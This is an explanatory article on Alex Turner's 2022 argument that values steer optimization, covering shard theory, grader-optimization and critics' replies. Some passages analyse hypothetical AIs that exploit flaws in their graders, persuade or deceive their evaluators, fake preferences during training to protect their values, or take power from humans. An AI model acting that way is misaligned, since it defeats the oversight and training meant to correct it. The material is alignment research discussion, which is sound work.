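# "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against": Alex Turner's argument and the replies to it

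## The ideas behind the slogan, up to October 2022

"Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against" is a claim about what it means for a mind, human or artificial, to want something. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, made it in November 2022 in the essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. He published the essay on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Much of the early work on alignment described a very capable AI as a machine that scores every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score. Such a machine has to score every plan correctly, because a strong enough search will find any errors in the scoring.

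Turner argued that values are decision-influences, not a score of this kind. A decision-influence is something inside an agent that makes certain actions or plans more likely in certain contexts. A person who values candy will reach for it when hungry, buy it, and perhaps collect it. The person can do all this without searching for the experience that would most excite the brain's candy-wanting circuits, so those circuits do not have to withstand such a search.

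Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that an agent that values something does not search for ways to exploit flaws in that value. The second is that the value can therefore be imperfect and still work. The third is that training can produce such an agent. Turner and a few others had worked out most of the supporting ideas earlier in 2022, but the view they were criticizing is older.

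### The maximizer and its errors

In June 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist listed, in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the assumptions that writers on alignment tended to make about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability. They tended to assume that an AGI has a single final goal, that nothing inside the machine ever changes that goal, and that its outermost process is a search for the best way to serve it. On this view, the outer process controls the machine's skills and is never controlled by them. A chess routine, for example, tries to win at chess, while the outer process decides whether chess is worth playing at all.

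Mathematically, the goal is a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent predicts where each plan p would lead and picks the plan with the highest U(p), an operation written as argmax. Let V be what the designers wanted and e the error they made in writing it down, so that U(p) = V(p) + e(p). A plan can then rank highest because it is good, because the error raises its score, or both. The errors may be too small to matter when the agent compares a few everyday plans, but the set of all possible plans may include some where e is larger than any real benefit could be, and the agent will pick one of those.

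Economists know a mild version of this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, which says that once people make a measure into a target, it stops measuring well. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to productivity than before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, applied the idea to AI in *Goodhart's Curse*. Even an AI with no ill will looks for very high values of U, the measure it is given, and those lie disproportionately where U exceeds V, the true value. If the designers use smiles as a stand-in for happiness, the highest score may go to a universe full of microscopic smiley faces.

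The obvious fix is to have the AI treat U as a guess about V and improve the guess as it learns. Yudkowsky replied that someone still has to define what the AI is guessing at, and that definition can also contain an error. Suppose the designers define human values by reference to human brains. A less advanced AI, unsure what those values are, listens when people object. A more advanced AI scans a brain, concludes that by that definition people want heroin above all, and no longer learns anything from their shouts of "stop".

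The generality of the danger is less clear than the examples suggest. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for it, and he gave a case where it does not arise. If two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest value of the observable one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. The philosopher Sven Neth has since examined when maximizing a proxy does harm, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a second gap to the one between what developers intend and what they specify, since training does not reliably give a model even the specified goal.

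### How fast errors grow with search

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a related effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because options whose value is overestimated are more likely to be chosen. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes their illustration: if three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates carry normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

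The table below extends that case as an illustration. Its middle column gives the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives tables and formulas for this average. For the right-hand column, which concerns a different sort of error, suppose that one plan in a million hits a flaw in the scoring rule and gets an enormous score, and that the agent draws its candidate plans at random.

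| Plans compared | Average excess in the winner's score, ordinary noise | Chance that at least one plan hits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 63% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.4 | practically 100% |

The excess from ordinary noise grows very slowly with the number of plans. It is never more than the square root of 2 ln n, so going from a hundred plans to a million less than doubles it. The flaw, by contrast, is irrelevant to an agent that considers three plans but more likely than not to decide the outcome for one that considers a million. The 63% figure assumes that the agent samples plans blindly. An agent that understands the scoring rule and wants a high score can work out where the flaw is and go straight to it.

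Noise in an agent's estimates does more damage when it is uneven across actions. Yudkowsky imagines five actions worth 10 each, with estimates that are off by about 2, and five worth −20, with estimates that are off by about 100. The agent will choose one of the bad actions roughly nine times in ten because their estimates vary so widely. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior expectation of how good options usually are and to discount surprising estimates, especially noisy ones. How well this works depends on the prior, and Yudkowsky worried that a search over a vast space would find the prior's flaws as well.

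The danger depends heavily on where an agent's candidate plans come from. A person choosing between three research projects suffers only a little from the optimizer's curse. Turner's November 2022 argument relies mainly on this difference in where plans come from, and on the claim that an agent with real values has no reason to look for the flaw in its own evaluation of plans.

### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of essays that began to appear on 14 July 2022, is about what such values might be made of. Quintin Pope and Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, started from people, the one known case of a general intelligence that comes to care about others. They assumed that most of the brain's detailed wiring starts out random, that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next,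 and that it also learns by reinforcement, in which a simple inborn reward signal strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. The genome cannot build in a love of juice, because the concept of juice forms during life and at no predictable spot in the brain. At most it can build in a circuit that responds to sugar.

Their main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The baby happens to sip, her sugar circuit fires, and the reward strengthens the crude routine that had just run, something like "if a pouch is in view, reach for it". Later she has a rough model of the room and knows that there is a pouch behind her. She happens to turn round, sees it and drinks, and the reward also strengthens turning round when juice is behind her. After many such episodes, the routines draw on her model of the world and her ability to plan, and together they make up a juice-shard. A shard is an influence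 on decisions that past reinforcement has built up, and it is strongest in situations like the ones that built it.

Several shards may be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as "bidding" on plans, a metaphor for raising or lowering the chance that the person adopts a plan. The juice-shard bids for plans that the baby expects to end in drinking juice, not for plans that end in the sugar circuit firing, because the reward strengthened the thoughts that came before it, and those were about pouches and reaching. If someone later offers the grown child a wire that stimulates the circuit directly, her juice-shard bids against it because she can foresee a life with less juice.

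Turner's more general conclusion, that reward is not the optimization target, became the title of a companion essay in the sequence. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that were running, which were about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no motive to press it, since the trash would stay on the floor and the robot would only become more inclined to press buttons. Training can select for high reward without producing an agent that cares about reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, few of whom care about genetic fitness. Turner made the claim mainly for one family of training methods and allowed that agents might come to care about reward in a weaker, secondary way. He had not yet analysed what happens when the agent starts out as a language model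 already trained on text about reward, a gap that matters for the later tests of reward-seeking in trained models.

All this was thin evidence about values. Pope and Turner called the juice story speculation and left out the hedges for brevity. They pointed to familiar behaviour that fits the theory. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. One would expect this if concern for children grew out of face-to-face encounters, but it also fits any other theory in which nearness matters. Readers also objected that twin studies find that a large share of the variation in personality and political attitudes is inherited. One reply was that genes could influence how the brain learns without specifying what it learns to value.

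*Shard Theory: An Overview*, an August 2022 summary by a member of Turner's circle, said that the attempt would probably not succeed and admitted that the theory had no good account of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age. Its description of shards also fits poorly with the later slogan. It presents them as what a utility function looks like in an agent too small to hold one, rather than as an alternative to utility functions. If an agent's shards negotiated perfectly, it says, the agent would come to resemble a maximizer of some blend of them.

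### Wrapper-minds

On 17 June 2022, a month before the sequence began, nostalgebraist named and criticized the old picture in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). The post defines a wrapper-mind, in effect, as an agent that uses all its intelligence to pursue one fixed goal, which its own thinking cannot revise. nostalgebraist argued that human values are different, most clearly in how they depend on beliefs. Parents say that they love a child unconditionally. Taken literally, that love would have to extend to the child's corpse, which is made of the same matter, or survive a machine that turned the child's mind into Napoleon's. Real love has conditions, many of which the parent has never thought about, and it can adjust when the parent learns that things like this machine exist.

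Values also change as a person matures. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a branch of physics, at thirty. A wrapper-mind would use the abilities of the thirty-year-old, and eventually abilities far beyond any human's, to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It would keep doing so even though it was clever enough to see that the idea was confused.

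nostalgebraist added that humans are not wrapper-minds and that, as far as anyone could tell, most machine-learning models were not either, so a superintelligence need not be one. nostalgebraist described the post as more poetic than argumentative. The human example shows that human-like intelligence can do without a fixed goal, but it gives little evidence about much stronger minds. A changeable goal is also not enough for safety. Donald Hobson, a commenter, imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat and from then on maximizes staples.

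Turner welcomed the post and restated the parent's case in terms of shards. In his view, the parent's love had always influenced decisions in some states of mind and not in others, and the Napoleon machine only makes the parent aware of this.

The most serious reply came from Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the forum. Nesov wrote that even if humans and early AGIs are not wrapper-minds, the question for the future is whether they will build wrapper-minds or turn into them. The standard reasons for expecting this were that consistent decision-making seems to imply a fixed goal, that training pressure favours agents with one, and that a civilization without a wrapper-mind would waste most of the universe's potential. Thane Ruthenis later argued the second point at length in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*.

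Turner found little evidence in this, and asked why consistency should imply a wrapper-mind, what exactly the pressure was, and what it acted on. Nobody had observed training produce an agent with a single goal that is active in every context, and Turner offered to bet on what researchers would find inside trained networks. Turner also doubted that wrapper-minds are the best at achieving goals, if the term means agents that search all plans for the one with the highest score.

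Nesov answered that Turner was contesting the wrong conclusion. Nesov agreed that human values do not have the wrapper form, and had cited the standard reasons without necessarily accepting them. The claim that mattered to Nesov was that people, or AGIs much like people, would eventually do well to build wrapper-minds to manage the universe. Turner's questions do not address that claim, because an agent with flexible, context-bound values can still decide that a maximizer is the right tool for managing the universe. A commenter called interstice thought that building a maximizer directly was dangerous, because a small mistake in its function could destroy everything of value. A small mistake in the design of many humanlike agents might still leave them able to bargain their way to a good result. Interstice also suggested that a mature civilization might behave as if it were maximizing a single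 function without any of its members resembling a maximizer.

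## Turner's argument of November 2022

Turner made the case in three LessWrong essays in November 2022. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, written with Garrett Baker, another contributor to shard theory, appeared on 18 November and argued against a common way of designing an AI. Many readers missed the point, so Turner tried again on 26 November with *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* followed on 29 November and set out the alternative in three theses, the second of which is the slogan in this report's title.

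### The actor and the grader

Turner and Baker attacked a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, a stock example in the field because the goal is so simple. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield, and they train the actor to want the highest score. Researchers call building the grader outer alignment and training the actor inner alignment.

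When both tasks go as planned, the actor wants high scores, and diamonds matter to it only as a means of getting them. This is a problem because it gives the actor a reason to find any plan that the grader would overrate. An actor that fully shares the aim its designers gave it therefore looks for adversarial inputs, which are plans that score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Turner and Baker illustrated this with an imagined mother whose son goofs off at school. She can give him one of two motives. With the first, he becomes "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. He judges each plan with a mental model of her, which rates it for effort and for behaviour and adds the two ratings. With the second, he becomes "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, and who drops any plan in which he expects to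 slack off.

At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her slightly overrates plans that keep him near the gym. He works a little less and spends a little more time near the gym. Years later, when he is much smarter, he works out her evaluation procedure in detail. He finds that if he writes certain runes on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Once he is superintelligent, he may build a second AI to persuade her. Even if he picked at random among the top-scoring plans, he would probably pick one like this, provided that building the persuader takes fewer steps than persuading her himself. Fewer required steps leave more of the plan free to vary, so more of the possible plans include them.

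Value-child can become just as clever and never look for the runes, because runes do not get his schoolwork done. Turner and Baker acknowledged that something else might well go wrong with him.

The story is true almost by definition, since a child who wants only high ratings will take them however he can. It matters because Turner thought that serious proposals for safe AI would produce evaluation-children. The second essay called on researchers to abandon several of them:

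- approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest;
- approval-based amplification, where AI help makes the overseer more capable and the agent's final aim is still a high rating;
- those forms of indirect normativity in which the AI optimizes the verdict of an idealized judge, such as a simulated civilization of great wisdom.

Turner made exceptions to his argument. An approval-directed agent with only a handful of possible actions has few chances to find a bad one that scores well. An AI could also work out which program a wise group of designers would recommend, run it and shut itself off. That AI would not be trying to get a high score, but Turner saw almost no chance of anyone building it in time.

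Turner doubted that the obvious fix, building a better grader, would work. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against actors of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. The design looks attractive because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. The argument behind his personal estimates is that this advantage disappears when the inventor knows how the checker works and shapes the plan to defeat it.

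Simpler goals do not seem to help either. Turner and Baker could not think of a grader for petting dogs, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe that would be secure if a superintelligent actor could try anything in the real world to raise its score. These goals should have been much easier if the complexity of human values were the obstacle, so they concluded that the difficulty comes from a design that sets one part of the machine to fool another. Borrowing a comparison from an older principle of AI safety, they pointed out that nobody building a toaster adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. In a follow-up of 2 December, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner called robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

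Turner and Baker also considered weaker forms of search. A satisficer accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold, but the plans that pass a high threshold may still mostly involve building a persuasive AI. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a starting distribution of plans, so someone has to find a distribution in which that fraction consists mainly of honest diamond-making. They conceded that capping the score would let some good plans tie for first place, but they expected many bad plans to tie with them.

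### What counts as grader-optimization

Some readers took the argument as an attack on any use of scores. On 26 December Turner clarified that in grader-optimization, the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor is optimizing. That definition excludes several familiar practices.

Turner's argument was about what motivates the finished agent, not about the use of grades in training. Rewarding a robot for touching diamonds may lead it to want diamonds rather than the reward.

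The critique also applies when the grader does not physically exist, so it does not depend on the agent breaking into its grader and changing the score by hand. The score could be the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan if he were alive to think about it for a while. An older remedy for tampering has the agent judge every possible future by its current scoring rule, so that a future in which it has rewritten the rule looks no better. This remedy does not help here, because evaluation-child already judges plans by his current model of his mother and still looks for the runes.

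The critique also does not cover ordinary choice. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. They would be one if their only goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, and they would then happily accept a plan that tricks them into a high rating and leads to a dull day. The second essay ends with a quiz about two men called Bill. Both plan and judge their plans, but only the second has a favorable judgment as his goal. The first finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds gone, and decides how long he can think before acting. The second lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself.

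Turner and Baker separately objected to argmax over all possible plans. An agent that chooses this way need not want high scores, but it ends up with the same bad plans. Even a real value fails like any other grader when it is used as the target of an exhaustive search. In one of their examples, an agent has a humanlike desire for diamonds, and each plan is scored by how strongly the agent's diamond-shard responds to it. The winning plan will probably be full of objects that activate the agent's concept of a diamond more strongly than diamonds do.

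Argmax is harmless in trivial cases. One correspondent proposed a rule that scores sitting in a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way as 1, and everything else as 0. An agent that maximizes this score will sit and chew in that way. Turner accepted the example and narrowed his claim to plans that the designers want but could not have written out themselves.

### Values as parts of a policy

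The third essay describes what an agent has instead of a grader. Let C be the set of mental contexts an agent can be in and A the set of actions it can take, including mental actions such as deciding what to think about next. The agent's policy, π: C → A, maps each context to an action. In a person, the policy is the brain. A shard, the reinforced influence on decisions that Pope and colleagues had described that summer, is one circuit within it.

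Turner's example is a candy-shard made of small rules, three of which run roughly as follows:

- If the thing at the centre of vision looks like candy, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, blood sugar is below 6 and the plan taking shape would put candy within reach, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The units are invented. A real candy-shard might contain a few thousand such rules, hammered into place by tens of thousands of rewarding episodes.

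If the candy shard lost its rule about salivating, the person would still buy candy, eat it and perhaps open a candy factory. The same would be true if the shard's hunger threshold were lowered from 20 to 14, or if it responded to "sweets" instead of "candy". A missing rule in a shard matters only in the situations where that rule would have applied, unlike an error in a maximizer's utility function. This is the first thesis, that decision-influences can work without being robust.

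Turner named some limits to this tolerance. If the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy throughout the shard, the person would eat flowers when hungry. It also matters how many situations activate the shard and how often they come up. Turner imagined a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself while he is somewhere else, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse. A bad influence confined to a rare context may therefore do little damage if the rest of the agent can anticipate it. Charles Foster, who commented on drafts of the essays, pointed out that a good influence learned in one context may likewise fail to activate in another where people are counting on it.

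Turner's slogan rests on a claim about what kind of thing a value is. He argued that "maximize my candy value" is literally a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. Argmax requires a function that gives every plan a number. A candy-shard instead takes in a context and makes some actions more likely, and it may not even rank its own outputs.

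A scientist could always find something to maximize, such as the firing rate of the shard's output neurons. But a search for whatever makes those neurons fire fastest would probably turn up a bizarre stimulus and no candy, even though the person cares about candy. So a perfect scan of a human brain would not yield a formula for human values that a powerful optimizer could safely maximize, and Turner doubted that the brain contains one. He also admitted that "maximize my values" usually just means doing as well as possible by what one cares about, and that "type error" is a pedantic reply to someone who means that.

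In Turner's account, values direct the optimization. The candy-shard uses the person's knowledge and planning ability to change the world so that more candy is in reach. The second essay illustrates this with an openly speculative account of value-child's first day with his new values. His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in Mr. Buck's math class and learn less. His hard-work shard makes staying less attractive and directs his planning at the cause of the problem. He asks a boy called Steven about a homework problem and starts walking away. He has made and judged a plan without ever aiming for a high rating.

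The type error alone cannot establish the slogan. Turner's own sketch of a planning agent includes a diamond-shard that returns a number for each plan, so something could in principle search for plans with high scores. Turner therefore also has to explain why the agent would not run that search.

### Why an agent would avoid fooling itself

The third thesis gives the reason for reflective agents, which can predict the results of their own thinking and choose what to think about next. A writer does this when wondering whether five more minutes on a paragraph will improve it. Such choices are decisions, so the agent's values steer them as they steer any other decision.

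Suppose an agent wants diamonds and has to decide what to work on. It could improve its method of making them, or it could start examining plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, some of which would trick it into giving the plan an enormous score. It predicts that examining those plans would leave it deluded and with few diamonds, so it works on its method. Turner distinguished two evaluations. If the agent considered the hostile plan in detail, it would give the plan the largest number its software can hold. But the agent first evaluates whether to consider the plan, and it scores that option −1 because it leads to fewer diamonds, so it never evaluates the plan in detail.

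A grader-optimizer that makes the same prediction has a reason to go ahead, because it is trying to get an enormous score, even an undeserved one. The self-knowledge that helps value-child avoid adversarial inputs therefore helps evaluation-child find them.

Vivek Hebbar, who had discussed these ideas with Turner, offered another account of the same restraint. In Hebbar's version, the agent is loyal to some ideal utility function and treats its own judgment as a rough approximation to it. The agent gives the plan "search everything and take the top scorer" a low rating because it knows its judgment has blind spots. Turner liked the account but saw no need for the ideal function. In Turner's view, a person is shards "all the way down, and all the way up". An agent can still be wrong on this view, but its mistakes are about the world, such as expecting diamonds and not getting them.

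Turner conceded that value-child can badly misjudge a plan. The commenter tailcalled imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dying after he asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the surgery is an overrated plan in the sense at issue. He claimed only that value-child did not go looking for a plan he would overrate. Other people can look for such plans, and Turner expected value-child to be fooled if someone who wanted him to work as little as possible controlled what he saw.

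Turner also conceded that shards can mislead each other, which fits the slogan less well than his other concessions. Suppose one of a person's shards wants a golden laptop. It may win the altruism-shard's support by stressing that spending stimulates the economy and so helps people. Turner identified this with motivated reasoning. In such a case, one part of the mind optimizes against another part's values. Turner thought that the problem should disappear once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach a settlement, but he did not show that it would. This reduces the second thesis to the claim that no shard tries to fool itself, which is weaker than the claim that nothing in the agent optimizes against the agent's values.

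The reflection argument also depends on the agent recognizing a dangerous line of thought before following it far enough for the danger to take effect. That is easy when the thought is "simulate hostile superintelligences" and harder when it looks like ordinary research. Turner answered that such mistakes should stay rare because nothing in the agent optimizes for them.

### Structure, tolerance and training

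The essays support the three claims behind the slogan to very different degrees. The reflection argument supports the structural claim, that an agent does not try to fool its own values. This claim holds for bad values as much as for good ones. An AI that wants paperclips has no more reason to deceive itself about paperclips than value-child has to deceive himself about homework.

The claim about tolerance therefore needs its own support. Turner compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Turner thought superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, while an AI devoted to evaluations of diamonds would not. This suggests that a real value can be somewhat off and still produce roughly the right thing, but it does not show how far off the value can be. Turner wrote in the same series that "you're dead" if a superintelligence mainly values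 paperclips, does not care about people and optimizes the whole future hard.

The three essays contain little about training. The mother in the story chooses which child to have. To explain how anyone could make such a choice with a real AI, Turner pointed to a proposal from the month before, which involved rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds. Turner later added a disclaimer that the point was to show that an AI that behaves well can be described in terms of values, but not by a design built on maximizing evaluations. The disclaimer added that the point was not to get good behaviour by assuming a good AI.

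A related confusion is between the grader-optimizer and the wrapper-mind, nostalgebraist's term for an agent with one fixed goal. Turner had sometimes discussed wrapper-minds as though they were grader-optimizers, but the two terms refer to different things.

| Agent | One fixed goal? | Main aim is a high score? | Response to a plan it knows would only seem to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | No | Rejects it |
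| Evaluation-child | Yes | Yes | Welcomes it if the score is high |
| Someone who wants, for one year, only to believe they are rich | No | Yes | Welcomes it |
| Value-child | No, several values | No | Rejects it |

A paperclip maximizer is fully a wrapper-mind, but it wants actual paperclips and would reject a plan that only convinced it that it had them. Turner noted in the second essay that one would not expect a paperclip AI to pursue its goal by grader-optimization. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* made a similar point about training, that a wrapper-mind could care about something correlated with its reward rather than the reward itself. The case against grader-optimization therefore does little to answer the older fear of a single-minded maximizer.

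Value-child is also closer to a wrapper-mind than he appears in the table. As he grows up, he works out how his values might drift and tries to prevent this, because a future self who cared less about hard work would work less hard. By contrast, the child in nostalgebraist's essay who loved spaceships at eight was free to end up loving physics.

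## Objections and replies, October 2022 to 2023

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed with Turner that an agent whose goal is high scores will try to trick whatever assigns them. But in long comment threads under the November essays, Shah questioned whether Turner had described a different kind of agent, and whether that kind would be easier to build.

### Turner's code and Shah's reading of it

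An appendix to *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* contains some pseudocode, a program written for human readers, for an agent that wants diamonds. Turner warned that it leaves a lot out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts with the plan of doing nothing. Its world model predicts what would happen, and its diamond-shard turns that prediction into a number.
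2. A generative model suggests five changes to the plan.
3. For each change, the world model predicts the consequences and the diamond-shard returns a number for them.
4. If the number is higher than the current plan's, the agent adopts the change.
5. The agent carries out the plan, which may consist of running some more specialized search. If the job isn't finished, it returns to step 2.

Shah called this a "bog-standard consequentialist". The loop that proposes changes looks like an actor, the diamond-shard looks like a grader, and the loop proposes changes only to raise the number. If this is grader-optimization, Turner had published a version of it that might work, and if it isn't, Shah asked what change to the code would make it so.

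Turner's first answer was to replace the diamond-shard with a "shard-shard", a part that cares about what the agent's diamond-evaluator will output. Shah wrote both shards as one-line functions, one that looks up the number of diamonds in the predicted future and one that looks up the evaluator's output there. The planning loop is the same in both cases, with the agent choosing plans by what a predictive model returns.

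A made-up case shows how much the swap matters. Plan A makes 100 diamonds. Plan B makes none, but causes the grader to wrongly give it a score of a million. Plan C makes 500 pieces of glass that the world model misclassifies as diamonds, and the grader makes the same error because it has no information beyond the world model's.

| | Predicted diamonds | Predicted output of a gullible grader | Predicted output of a grader that marks down tricks | Real diamonds |
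|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plan B | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Choice between A and B | A | B | A | |
| Choice among all three | C | B | C | |

Choosing between plans A and B, the agent that scores plans by predicted diamonds gets 100 diamonds, while the agent that scores them by the gullible grader's output gets none. Turner's distinction therefore affects behaviour, but the difference disappears once the grader recognizes that plan B is a trick. Shah made this point in reply, arguing that how badly such an agent does depends on its grader. An agent might work out fine if its grader can study plans carefully and gives low marks to any plan that would trick or replace it.

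Plan C is a problem for the diamond-valuing agent too, and similar plans can arise during honest work. Shah imagined an AI with fleets of diamond factories that finds a way to save energy at the cost of some impurities. Even a 0.001% saving is enormous at that scale, so the AI has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Its search for efficiency therefore keeps testing the limits of its concept of a diamond. Turner replied, as in the essays, that such an agent wants to avoid errors, but this helps only if the agent suspects one.

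Turner's second answer was that people with different values, such as a vegan activist and a businessman, think of different plans as well as rating them differently, because they have spent years caring about different things. An agent that training has rewarded for raising a grader's output will readily think of studying how the grader works. An agent that training has rewarded for diamonds has no history of success with such thoughts, so it would hardly ever consider Plan B, and Turner would be surprised to see it propose an attack on its own evaluator. Turner apologized for leaving this point out of the first answer and then criticizing Shah for relying on it.

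Shah didn't dispute most of this, but couldn't see how it changed the conclusion. If an agent is safe because of what training reinforced, anyone arguing that it is safe has to explain what training reinforced and how. The essays had set that aside to discuss how a finished agent is motivated.

Shah also asked for a definition of a grader-optimizer that met three conditions. It had to cover the agents that might come out of oversight schemes such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. It had to exclude Turner's code. And it had to imply a high chance of disaster for reasons that didn't apply equally to values-executing agents. Turner tried several wordings, including an agent whose decisions aim to maximize the output of some evaluative part, but thought none was good enough. Turner admitted to being "somewhat confused" about the exact line and to relying on examples for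 that reason. The examples do pick out something real, but without a definition they can't show that debate or approval-directed agents are grader-optimizers, which was the practical conclusion Turner wanted.

Turner tried to locate what was left of the disagreement by guessing how each of them would rate the work involved:

| Task | Kind of agent | Turner | Shah, as Turner guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
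| Getting the intended motivation into the agent | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Values-executing | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once it is there | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| | Values-executing | Hard | Hard |

Turner thought they differed mainly over the first task. The ratings are hunches, and getting a good outcome from a values-executing agent is rated hard even in Turner's column.

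### The conflict off-stage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thought the slogan sounded right only because it left out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds. The AI values diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from how the programmer understands them. It then finds a new way to make lots of diamonds that it considers wonderful and the programmer considers the exploitation of a loophole. The conflict, which Byrnes described as "off-stage", is between the AI and the programmer, and nothing inside the AI is working against its values.

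Byrnes also denied that tolerance for small errors is unique to values. A grader could compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and average the results, and it would work about as well with a few of the patterns removed. After further discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed their disagreement to unclear writing. That discussion led to the 26 December clarification that an agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. The clarification explains what Turner was objecting to, but the off-stage conflict remains.

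Shah had a similar worry about training. The mother in Turner's example gets value-child by choosing him, but she might have got "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. He keeps enrolling in harder courses, and his grades keep falling. Turner had argued that a value survives the loss of one of its many small rules, but Shah thought this was the wrong kind of damage to consider. He thought a trainer was more likely to reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, or to reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The second mistake could lead to a universe full of clear quartz. Shah accepted that values do the optimizing, which is why he expected wrong values to be disastrous.

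*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which Turner published a month before the essays, describes a way to give a model the right values. The trainers take a pretrained model and reward it for collecting diamonds. They also put other objects where the diamond was, vary the scene in other ways and penalize the model for approaching when no diamond is present, so that it doesn't learn to pursue gems, shiny things or objects in general. They do this before the model has learned to link its thoughts together over time or knows anything about the training process, because a more sophisticated model that valued shiny objects could act as if it preferred diamonds so that training would leave its values alone. An early model can only react, so it has to learn to react differently to diamonds than to other objects.

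Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied under the name So8res. He read the proposal as training the AI around diamonds and hoping that some care for diamonds "makes it across the gap". He expected training to leave the AI with various drives that had merely correlated with success during training. Whatever best satisfied those drives would probably not be diamond, he argued, even if by luck one of them was a diamond-shard. He added that even a partial success would not teach anyone how to aim an idealized mind with unlimited computing power.

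Turner rejected that last standard. An older statement of the diamond problem had assumed a maximizer that doesn't reflect on its own thinking, to simplify the problem. Turner suspected that this assumption makes the problem unsolvable, because real agents use reflection to avoid plans that would fool them. That is a fair reason not to start from the idealized case, but it doesn't answer the prediction about scattered drives. That prediction also applies to reflective agents, because an agent that values quartz will use reflection to protect that value.

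Shah saw wrong values as another case of Goodhart's law, and thought it unclear whether imperfect values or imperfect graders would fail more gracefully. Turner rejected the label because Goodhart's law concerns a measure that something is optimizing, and nothing is optimizing a shard. He thought the label would also lead people to expect an agent that looks for situations where its shard goes wrong. For example, a child who likes mocha, and whose parent likes lattes, isn't searching for drinks that the child rates more highly than the parent would. Turner agreed that an AI that wants paperclips will choose plans that are terrible for people, but he attributed this to the AI's reasons for taking power away from them.

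The distinction helps predict how things would go wrong but doesn't improve the outcome. Turner didn't claim otherwise, and was "quite worried" about superintelligent agents whose values were only partly right. One commenter feared that slightly strengthening the candy-shard could suddenly make it attractive to kill all humans and take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt shifts would occur, called them a key source of danger, and wanted to find out which changes in values cause them.

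Charles Foster argued to Shah that the problem had shrunk as well as moved, because a values-executing agent needs only the intended motivation, while a grader-optimizer also needs a grader that it can't exploit. Shah answered that both approaches depend on a deeper task, correctly judging the plans a model produces. He argued that trainers who can't do this will reward the wrong thoughts and instill the wrong values, and that being able to do it would mean they already had a robust grader.

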